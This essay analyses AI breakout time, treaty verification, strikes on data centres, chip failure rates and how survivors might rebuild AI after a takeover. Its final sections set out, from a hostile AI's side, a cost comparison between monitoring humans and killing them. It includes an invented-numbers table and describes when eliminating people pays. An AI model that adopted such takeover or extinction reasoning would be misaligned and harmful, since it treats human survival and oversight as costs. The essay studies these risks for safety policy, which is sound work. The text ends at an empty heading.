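Scher and colleagues define breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, since many are open-weight and nobody can recall them. The treaty would restrict research into better training methods, because these would let a violator reach the same result with fewer chips. To enforce this, governments would interview researchers and track where they worked.

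The treaty would give countries 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, where other countries could monitor the chips and quickly disable them if the owner cheated. A virtual arsenal depends on factories that can survive an attack, but the treaty would leave the means of building AI exposed so that no country could race ahead safely.

Other clauses are meant to keep breakout time from shrinking. The treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, could cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to build superintelligence quickly after leaving the treaty. The council would also have to approve every sale of chip-making equipment. Otherwise a country might join the treaty, build a chip industry with other members' help, and then withdraw.

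North Korea kept its nuclear plants when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the AI treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that year, hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also suggest optional measures that would make leaving even harder, such as a switch that lets each power permanently shut off the other's chips.

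A government planning a breakout might ignore the exit procedure, expel the inspectors and start training the same day. Other countries would then have to rely on what the draft calls protective actions, which could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing. The treaty's members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. That promise might hold if the target were a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping it after an attack on its own territory.

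Under the treaty, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the council ordered an inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors to the suspected site within 24 hours. But both council members would have to agree to an inspection, so either could block one on its own soil. Each member would remain free to rely on its own spies and satellites and to act without the council's approval.

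Scher and colleagues acknowledge that breakout time may be too short as long as large numbers of chips exist. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if the world got rid of its AI chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the more permissive treaty so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning.

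### How breakout time shrinks during a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how breakout time changes after a pause begins. It considers two countries that have agreed to stop advancing, one six months behind the other, and estimates how soon the follower would catch up if it secretly broke the agreement.

The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the follower has a lot to learn and fades as it draws level. If G is the gap between the two countries, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, the follower catches a halted leader after:

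T = (1 / δ) × ln(1 + δG / a)

If diffusion at first supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress (so δG / a = 4) and closes 13.3 per cent of the gap each month, the follower needs ln(5) / 0.133, or about 12 months, twice its original lag. In the full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI improves. Gan adjusted that model's values to keep the 12 months, a starting figure that is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

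Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore has four times as much compute to close the same gap, and closes it faster. This is as if Iran had kept to its limit on enriched uranium while continuing to add centrifuges.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter cheating, per month | Is the agreement still worth its cost? |
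|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

A fixed deadline for detecting cheating would therefore fail. A one-year deadline could be adequate when the pause begins, but if the follower started cheating a year into the pause and inspectors found out ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader even though the inspectors had met their deadline.

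The last two columns come from a simple game. Each country gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1 point if they race. A country that breaks out and escapes a timely response gets 3.2, while one caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1. If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

(p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 3.2) ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that probability and must monitor more intensively, which costs more. The agreement is worth 1.5 points more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, 1.5 points pays for a detection rate of 0.0556 a month, and at that rate inspectors need 6.89 months to have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Gan calls this period the critical window. The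 follower's catch-up time falls below it 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. The points come from values placed on survival and control that are not based on evidence. Modest changes to the assumptions move the end date a long way. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the leader took two months to respond to a discovery, or if compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even without diffusion, which is too fast for any agreement at the assumed cost. When Gan replaced the game's risks of catastrophe with the higher ones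 from the rest of the model, the agreement worked only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The standard of deterrence is also weak. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught may be enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Governments that feared extinction would presumably want better odds, which would require more monitoring. The finish line, overtaking a paused rival, is also questionable because it is different from reaching dangerous AI. In one of Gan's examples, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the most advanced stage first.

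The direction of change is more believable than the dates. If a country's chips keep accumulating, its breakout time will tend to fall even if its models stay the same. This strengthens the case for the draft treaty's cap on chip production, since a fixed stock of chips would remove the growth that drives Gan's result. A pause with a two-to-three-year target would need either such a cap or regular cuts to the chips and models it permitted. Gan also finds that if both countries did the same amount of safety research and could verify this, the agreement would be worth more to them and could last until month 25.5.

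### How long attacks on data centres would delay AI

If a country broke a pause, or had never agreed to one, its rivals might attack its data centres. A simulation published in 2026 estimates how much such attacks would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. It uses forecasts of each country's compute and of how quickly training methods improve. The target is a level of effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better methods. The simulation removes some of a country's compute and measures how much later that country reaches the target. The figures for China are the least certain. In the simulation, China has about 14 per cent of the world's compute, falling to 9 per cent by the time of an attack.

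| Attack | Effect |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute once | Very little delay |
| Attack chip production only | Up to nearly ten times more delay, but much less once powerful AI is close |
| Do both once | Little extra delay at best, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Do both, then destroy 90 per cent of new compute every month | The most delay |

The simulation suggests that such attacks would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In the simulation, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years.

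Destroying data centres once achieves little because most of the compute a country will use does not exist yet. Suppose its compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, after six months the country has 110 per cent of what it had before the attack, instead of 200 per cent. After two years it is only about 6 per cent behind where it would have been. Attacking chip production avoids this problem, but it works best early, when there is the least evidence of danger to justify starting a war.

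The attacked country could also pool its surviving compute. In the simulation, the government gives nine-tenths of it to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a single attack on both data centres and chip production. After a milder attack, the leading company can end up with more research compute than it would have had without the attack. For example, suppose it had a quarter of the country's compute and used 63 per cent of that for research, or about 16 per cent of the national total. If an attack destroyed 80 per cent of the country's compute and the company received nine-tenths of the rest, it would have 18 per cent of the original total, all for research.

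An attacker that wanted to hold back a country's AI for more than a few years would probably have to keep the country from replacing its losses, as inspections and sanctions did in Iraq after 1991. Nobody could easily impose such control on the United States or China.

The simulation may underestimate the delay. It assumes the attacked country keeps building data centres as planned, although investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure buildings a rival was likely to bomb. It counts only lost compute, so an attack that also killed researchers or destroyed stored models could cause a longer delay. It also assumes that AI will greatly speed up its own development. If it doesn't, better methods would take longer to make up for the lost chips.

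### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction the threat of sabotage would restrain governments without anyone having to carry it out. They think the threat is believable because a large lead in AI could give one country military dominance, which its rivals would want to prevent. Data centres are also expensive, exposed and slow to replace, which makes them easier to attack than to defend.

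The simulation casts serious doubt on the idea that bombing data centres could enforce such restraint indefinitely. A government that expects to lose two years may accept the loss and carry on. Two years could still matter in a close race, since a leader with a six-month head start would end up 18 months behind a rival that escaped retaliation. But the rival probably wouldn't escape, and both sides have nuclear weapons. The threat is also unequal, because in the simulation a Chinese first strike on American compute is almost infeasible. China would have more to destroy and forces less able to reach it, and would damage its own supply of imported chips.

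Barnett and Scher are unsure whether deterrence by sabotage would be stable. Each side would have to know which activities would provoke an attack, be able to detect them in time, and believe that its rival had both the means and the will to respond. AI companies would need security that keeps terrorists from stealing models but still lets foreign governments spy on the work and disrupt it. Large training runs are fairly easy to notice, but other countries might get no warning if a modest amount of further training could make an existing model dangerous.

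Barnett and Scher point out that repeated sabotage could also become harder, because each attack exposes a weakness that the victim can then fix. Stuxnet may have done this for Iran. An attacked AI project would probably move into protected sites under military control. Its staff would be more rushed and less willing to let outsiders check their work, so the attacker might gain time without making the project any safer.

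They also object that threatening sabotage to prevent domination by a rival may not prevent loss of control. The United States and China could each become confident that the other would not use AI to dominate it, and then both pursue profits by building AI they could not control. Deterrence between states would reduce this risk only if the states also threatened to sabotage projects they considered unsafe.

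Supporters can reply that bombing is the most extreme form of sabotage, and that cyberattacks or economic sanctions might slow a project with less risk of war. The simulation doesn't rule this out, since it covers only physical attacks on compute. Countries could also make deterrence more stable by letting each other inspect their data centres and by dismantling some of them, which would lengthen breakout times. This seems the most promising version of deterrence, but it would need much of the trust and inspection that a treaty needs. Barnett and Scher note that it would resemble their proposal for an off switch.

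### What survivors of a takeover would lack

None of these works considers people living under a hostile AI, so applying them to survivors of a takeover is an inference. They fit best after a shutdown, when governments still exist and have to stop one another from building again. The more the AI controls, the less the estimates apply, because they all assume a working state. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country without chips or a chip industry might need a decade or more, but they have in mind a government that can raise money, train engineers and trade with other countries. Survivors without a state would probably need much longer, if they could do it at all.

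New chips drive both the shrinking catch-up time in Gan's model and the quick recovery in the strike simulation. Survivors would probably get no new chips, and the chips they had hidden would gradually fail. Unless they found better training methods, their breakout time would lengthen every year, whereas a paused country's gets shorter. In Gan's model, about four-fifths of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, but survivors would learn little from the leader, because an AI that wanted to prevent rivals would have strong reason to keep its methods secret.

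A government can order companies to pool their chips, but survivors might have to collect theirs without the AI noticing. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. A hostile AI might be much better at searching. If survivors could hide only 16 of these chips, a training run of 10^24 operations would take them two years, and with the methods of 2025 the resulting model would probably be too weak to threaten anyone. A stored open-weight model would give them a much better start, since they could train it for another 10^23 operations in 73 days.

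The follower in Gan's model is also trying to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing. An AI that had taken over might keep improving, and in the model a follower can't overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's research. Survivors might not have to overtake the AI to threaten it, but the level of capability they needed to reach could rise while they worked.

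## What AI needs in place of fissile material

A bomb programme needs fissile material above all. People rebuilding AI would need chips, electricity, data and training know-how, though having an existing model's weights would let them skip much of the work. Some of these inputs would make rebuilding much faster than the nuclear comparison suggests, and others would make it slower.

### Chips, weights and know-how

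For estimating how long it would take to rebuild AI, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, although they are scarce and governments control their export, as with uranium. Chips can be reused for many training runs, just as centrifuges can be reused to enrich many batches of uranium, whereas the uranium itself becomes part of the bomb. Training does use up electricity. It also needs data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists with compute and algorithms as the drivers of AI progress, but the same data can be used for any number of runs.

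Model weights are the closest equivalent to a finished weapon, because whoever has them can skip the production process. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Companies also make many copies of a model during training and save earlier versions. Unlike a bomb, a model can be used repeatedly. Running it still requires chips, but according to Barnett, a leading model needs only a single cluster of a few chips to run, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 to train.

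Training know-how is more scattered. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe it as spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' minds. Their RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is about keeping this knowledge secret and lists 44 ways an adversary could get it. The scattering would also help survivors preserve it.

| Input | Copying | Hiding | Used up? | Wear | Replacement |
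|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Impossible | Easy in bomb-sized amounts | Yes | None that matters | More enrichment |
| Centrifuges | Each one needs building | Possible for a small plant | No | They break | Several countries make them |
| AI chips | Each one needs building | Hard in thousands | No | They fail over years | Very few factories |
| Finished bomb | Impossible | Easy | Yes | Some parts age | Build another |
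| Model weights | Almost free | Easy | No | None, if someone renews the storage | Another copy, or a new training run |
| Weapon know-how | Easy for documents, slow for skill | Easy | No | Fades as people retire | Relearning |
| Training know-how | Easy for code, slower for skill | Easy | No | Fades, though code and models preserve some | Relearning, perhaps with a model's help |

### How long a training run would take

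Suppose that survivors want to train a leading model from scratch. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, from a group that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so 5 × 10^26 operations is a reasonable guess for the biggest runs of 2026, up from about 10^26 the year before. If the survivors have 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and do useful work 40 per cent of the time, the formula for training time gives:

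(5 × 10^26) / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about 4.0 years

With 1,000 chips it would take about 40 years. Enrichment time depends on the number of centrifuges in the same way. The plant Iran kept under the 2015 agreement would have needed 13 months to make a bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, and a plant a tenth of the size would have needed almost 11 years.

A given uranium enrichment job takes as many separative work units (SWU) today as it did in 1945, but algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number of operations needed to train an AI model of a given ability. A group with few chips may therefore finish sooner if it waits for better methods before it starts.

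Let T be the training time with today's methods, and suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. A group that waits w years and then trains takes:

total time = w + T / g^w

This is shortest when the training itself takes 1 / ln(g) years, which gives:

shortest total time = (1 + ln(T × ln(g))) / ln(g)

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the group with 10,000 chips should wait 1.3 years and then train for 11 months, about 2.2 years in all. The group with 1,000 chips should wait 3.4 years and also train for 11 months, for a total of about 4.3 years. Losing nine-tenths of the chips adds only 2.1 years, which is the time methods take to become ten times more efficient.

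| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years with 10,000 chips | Years with 1,000 chips | Years added by the tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 39.6 | 35.6 |
| Twofold | 2.9 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Threefold | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Tenfold | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Sixtyfold | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The calculation assumes that a group can't switch methods once a run has begun. A group that could adopt each improvement as it appeared would start at once and finish in about 1.5 years with 10,000 chips. The calculation also leaves out experiments and failed runs, which would add time.

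Aiming for a less capable model would also shorten the rebuilding. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. A thousand chips could do that training in four months without any new methods. Whether such a model would be useful to survivors depends on what they wanted it for.

### Whether methods would keep improving

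Everything in the table depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates, based on how fast the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability fell over time.

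None of these figures is reliable, because researchers have to fit trends to a handful of models. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and tests of ability become too easy within a few years. Epoch AI mentions one such fit that gave an absurd 30,000-fold improvement a year. A simpler check supports a lower figure of two- to fivefold a year. It compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same compute to train but does much worse on a standard test of knowledge.

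Survivors would be rebuilding something that already existed, so the right measure is how quickly developers have caught up with existing models in the past. Epoch AI thinks most of the gains may have come from better training data, including text that stronger models wrote. Survivors could still use any data they had saved, but nobody would be releasing stronger models for them to learn from.

Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a new method doubles efficiency for a run of 10^15 operations and multiplies it a thousandfold for one of 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found this pattern in comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15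 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. By this account, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Their gains were so large because companies kept building larger clusters. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the conclusion extends the trend 100,000 times beyond that.

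If it is right, a group with a fixed or shrinking stock of chips would progress much more slowly than the industry did, and might be unable to invent the next big improvement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review of past work which found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Survivors would keep every method they already knew, but without a research community they might be closer to the first row of the table than the third. In the first row, losing chips sets back an AI project exactly as much as losing centrifuges sets back an enrichment plant.

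### A surviving model as a head start

Survivors might not have to start from scratch, because thousands of people have downloaded open-weight models, which are not far behind the best private ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests. The lag is longer in some areas, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model in that area was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

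On any of these measures, losing every private model would set people back by less than a year, provided they kept an open-weight model and the chips to run it. No nuclear programme has had a comparable fallback, and Obeidi's buried centrifuge parts were a poor substitute. Makrehchi contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

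A surviving model could also help people train a new one through distillation, in which the new model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. This can take far less compute than learning from raw data. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. If distillation reduced compute by the same proportion in the example above, training would take about six weeks on 10,000 chips or 14 months on 1,000. These estimates are optimistic because DistilBERT was tiny by modern standards. Distillation also does little to produce a model better than its teacher, and the new model may pick up some of its teacher's aims, which would defeat the purpose if the teacher was a version of the AI that had escaped control.

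A surviving model would be most valuable for doing research. Barnett notes that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress without a new large training run. Such a model might supply the yearly improvement that survivors could not produce themselves, which would move them back down the table. However, it would have to run on the same chips that survivors needed for training, and its ideas would still need testing. Epoch AI leans towards the view that a shortage of compute would hold back even automated researchers, though it sees a lot of room for disagreement. The shortage would be far worse with a thousand chips instead of a million.

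### How fast chips fail

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the highly enriched fuel that France shipped to Iraq in 1980 had not measurably decayed when Saddam's scientists planned to use it ten years later. Chips last for years, but estimates of how many vary widely.

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up interruptions with permanent failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta trains on 100,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip), something fails every 18 minutes, though many of these failures need only a restart or a software fix. In an ordinary run all the chips have to stop and restart together, which takes ten minutes, so they do useful work only 44 per cent of the time. Meta raised this to 80 per cent by letting the healthy groups of chips carry on without the faulty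 one. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every three hours and one of 1,000 every 30 hours, so survivors with a small cluster would lose much less time to interruptions than Meta does.

Permanent failures would matter more to them, because they could not order replacements. SpaceDaily reports that a Meta study found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM has had hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that the manufacturer had to repair many of them. If no repairs were possible and each failure disabled a different machine, IBM's rate would remove between a fifth and nearly half of the machines in a year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on an American research computer and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more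 chips than the work itself required.

The longest good record of how long GPUs last comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 of them from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses their average life of 2.8 years to derive a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. That average includes GPUs that ran hot and some that failed unusually early. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looks only at the best-cooled GPUs, which sat at the bottom of each cabinet, where the cold air came in. More than 95 per cent of those were still working after three years, and between 60 and 90 per cent or more after six, depending on how close they were to the air supply. Together, these figures suggest that a chip's life depends heavily on its cooling, which survivors might struggle to provide.

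Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives AI chips a useful life of only one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced a very similar claim to an anonymous investor's post quoting an anonymous Google employee, apparently from a paid interview. He contrasts it with a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020. Companies also replace chips that still work because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years, which seems reasonable for a well-run data centre.

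In the rebuild example, 1,000 chips would take 40 years to finish the run if none of them failed. If chips instead fail at a constant rate of δ a year and nobody replaces them, they will do as much work in total as the full original stock would do in 1/δ years. At a rate of 0.09, that is about 11 years of work, so the chips would wear out with less than a third of the run done.

| Failure rate per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years with 10,000 chips | Years with 1,000 chips |
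|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4.0 | 39.6 |
| 0.09 | None | 4.9 | Never finishes |
| 0.3 | None | Never finishes | Never finishes |
| 0 | Threefold | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.09 | Threefold | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | Threefold | 2.9 | 5.8 |

These figures are pessimistic because they assume that every failure is permanent and that chips wear out just as fast while the group waits. Even so, wear adds at most a year and a half if methods keep improving threefold a year, but it can make the run impossible if methods don't improve at all. Gan's model of a paused country never reaches this limit because its compute grows throughout. A centrifuge plant can reach it because centrifuges also break, but the uranium already enriched stays enriched. A half-finished training run also keeps its value if someone saves the weights, though the model may be too weak to use.

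### How hard chips are to replace

Nobody could learn to make advanced AI chips under sanctions, as Iran did with centrifuges. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading chips, mainly in Taiwan, and three companies make most of the fast memory they need. TSMC in turn depends on ASML's lithography machines, which can weigh 165 tons each. Even with access to the whole world economy, the industry can't expand quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build and that chip output now limits how fast companies can add compute. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

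Survivors might be able to restart an older, simpler factory. Epoch AI finds that the performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, so a chip ten years behind would be roughly 110 times slower. A group would then need about 1.1 million old chips and far more electricity to match 10,000 new ones. The gap might be smaller, because part of the growth came from better designs, which survivors could reuse.

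The existing stock is large enough to offset some of this. The five biggest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, so 10,000 would be one in every 2,000. Governments have already lost track of many more than that. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Anyone trying to prevent a rebuild by destroying chips would have to destroy nearly all of them or wait for the rest to wear out. But Barnett says the vast majority of the world's compute sits in relatively few large data centres, so they could remove most of it fairly quickly.

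Training also needs a lot of power. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, so 10,000 of them need 10 megawatts before counting cooling, roughly what 10,000 American homes use. The 100 kilowatts needed for Marvin Miller's small enrichment plant would run only about 100 chips. Electricity would be a much bigger obstacle for survivors without a working grid than it is for a secret nuclear programme. Running a stored model on a few chips, though, would take only a few kilowatts.

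### How much of the know-how is written down

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that some of the skill of making nuclear weapons exists only in people. Training a large model takes such skill too. During a run on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that were making faulty calculations, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of two trillion in the model had jumped to enormous values, and the engineers had to work backwards from those numbers to the machine that had produced them. Researchers also need judgement about which ideas to try. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many improvements look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones.

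AI developers can turn much more of their skill into software than weapon makers could. Meta's program for finding faulty machines picked the right one in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 deliberate failures. Anyone with a copy would have part of the engineers' skill without having met them. Developers also publish papers and release training code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Survivors with a small cluster would need less of the rarest expertise, since many of Meta's problems appear only with tens of thousands of chips.

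A stored model might preserve skill as well as information. A model that can write training code, read error logs and suggest repairs can do some of an engineer's work, and copying it is far quicker than training an apprentice. Its training data would include less about the practices that companies keep secret, and it could not replace a failed power supply or rewire a cluster. Its output might also be wrong in ways that inexperienced people would not notice.

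The worst gaps would probably be in details that nobody had thought to record, like the impurity that made Fogbank work. Engineers usually find such details through repeated attempts, and survivors would get few. In the example with 1,000 chips, the final run takes 11 months even after years of improvements in methods. If a mistake in the settings made it fail near the end, the group would have lost most of a year and would start the next attempt with fewer working chips.

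## Whether the ability to rebuild gives a misaligned AI a reason to eliminate humanity

Survivors with hidden chips might need several years to train a leading AI, or might never finish. Soares's argument that an AI would kill people to stop them depends heavily on how long they would take, although *But why would the AI kill us?* gives no figure for it. The argument has four premises:

1. Survivors could build another superintelligence if the first AI left them alone.
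2. The new superintelligence could threaten the first one.
3. Killing people would cost the first AI less than stopping them in some other way.
4. The first AI has no other reason to keep people alive that outweighs this saving.

Soares defends the third premise in a footnote, where he says people would try to subvert any monitoring and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" In another footnote, he suggests that the AI would not wait until it could turn people's atoms into something more useful, because people might create other AIs in the meantime. He treats all this as an extra reason for the AI to eliminate humanity, since he thinks an indifferent AI would want people's energy and matter even if they could never rebuild.

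The second premise needs more support than Soares gives it. A rival would start with a few hidden chips, while the first AI would hold most of the world's chips and could use them to build stronger successors. But the rival could be a problem without winning. One commenter on the essay suggests that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave people out of the negotiations. The first AI would then have to share what it could have kept for itself, so it would have a reason to prevent a rival even if the two would never fight.

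### The detection rule from the AI's side

An AI that let people live would be in a similar position to the negotiators who limited Iran's breakout time in 2015. Breakout time here would be the time survivors needed to build a system that could threaten the AI. As long as this was longer than the AI needed to detect and respond to an attempt, the AI could stop every attempt, and killing people would not make it any safer. The motive Soares describes therefore requires either that survivors could finish before the AI stopped them, or that preventing them from finishing would take the AI more effort than killing them.

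A group with 1,000 hidden chips would need more than four years to train a leading model, even if methods improved threefold a year. An AI that took eight months to detect the work and respond, like the governments in the earlier Iranian example, would still have years to spare. But eight months would be far too slow to stop a group with 16 chips and a stored open-weight model, which could give the model substantial further training in 73 days. That model would probably be too weak to threaten an AI that had already defeated the world's governments. The threat to the AI would be greater if a little extra training could make a stored model much more capable, which nobody can rule out.

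The AI would also have to stop every rival. If its monitoring left a 1 per cent chance each decade that a rival would get through, the chance of at least one getting through in a thousand years would be 63 per cent. Killing everyone would end that risk. This supports Soares's view, although the AI would presumably grow stronger over that time, so a project that could threaten it in the first decade might be harmless by the tenth.

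Ignoring the direct cost of an attack, the AI's choice comes down to comparing two costs:

cost of leaving people alive = monitoring + (chance that a rival gets through × loss)

cost of killing people = (chance that the attack backfires × loss) + value of people to the AI

The table uses invented numbers. Everything the AI hopes to gain is worth 100, and the AI loses all of it if a rival gets through or an attack backfires.

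| Situation | Monitoring | Chance that a rival gets through | Cost of leaving people alive | Chance that an attack backfires | Value of people to the AI | Cost of killing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI still needs people's work | 5 | 20% | 25 | 10% | 60 | 70 |
| The AI has its own factories | 5 | 20% | 25 | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| It has factories, but people can retaliate | 5 | 20% | 25 | 40% | 0 | 40 |
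| It has factories and has taken people's chips | 3 | 2% | 5 | 10% | 0 | 10 |

The second row is the only one in which the AI loses less by killing people than by leaving them alive. With other numbers, this could be true of more rows, but the ability to rebuild doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to kill. The AI's other options and its need for people matter as much.

### A weak AI just after a takeover

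Christiano thinks this motive is most plausible for a weak AI, but he considers conflict between powerful AIs an even more likely cause of human extinction. An AI competing with others might take resources that people need to live, because moving a few days faster could get it a much larger share of everything. The ability to rebuild would add little to that danger, since the rivals would already exist.

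Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the first AI would soon be strong enough to monitor people with little effort, which weakens his argument about rebuilding. But a hidden rival might also go from harmless to dangerous within days, leaving the first AI very little time to respond.

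An AI that had just taken control might also need people. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI Impacts expects chips to last five to seven years. The AI would then need the chip industry to replace them, and much of that industry's know-how exists only in its engineers' minds.

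The AI could try to learn all this work first, but to be confident that it could manage alone, it would have to practise making chips and running a grid. People would notice that much more easily than lies about its aims. It could instead persuade or force the workers to help, but they live in many countries and it would need nearly all of them. AI Impacts accepts that an AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival. Such an AI would also have less reason to seek power.

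A reader objected that AI Impacts overstates the difficulties because it doesn't try to solve them as an AI would. An AI could, for example, keep people alive until its own factories worked. Dependence on people therefore only delays the motive to kill them. The delay is important, though, because people would need the same factories to build a rival. They are best able to rebuild while they run the chip industry, which is also when the AI most needs them. Once the AI can run the industry alone, it can do without people, but by then they have lost most of their ability to rebuild.

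The motive would be strongest somewhere between these two points. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI can overpower people but still has something to fear from them or to gain from their work. He isn't sure this zone exists, because any AI able to dominate people might already be too strong to fear them. If it does exist, force could still be risky for the AI, because people might retaliate using weaker AIs they still controlled, or ally with one of its rivals. Bales thinks trading with people might sometimes be a safer way to get their work and keep them peaceful.

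An AI might pass through this zone quickly, but *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* explains why AIs might remain in it longer. The first AIs to match human ability might worry that a superintelligence would not share their aims either, and refuse to build one until they knew how to control it, which could take decades. During that time, they would have an advantage over people, but not an overwhelming one, and people would still have AIs of their own. The essay places the risk of extinction mainly in this period, before any AI is strong enough to keep people alive safely and with few resources.

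### Taking chips instead of killing people

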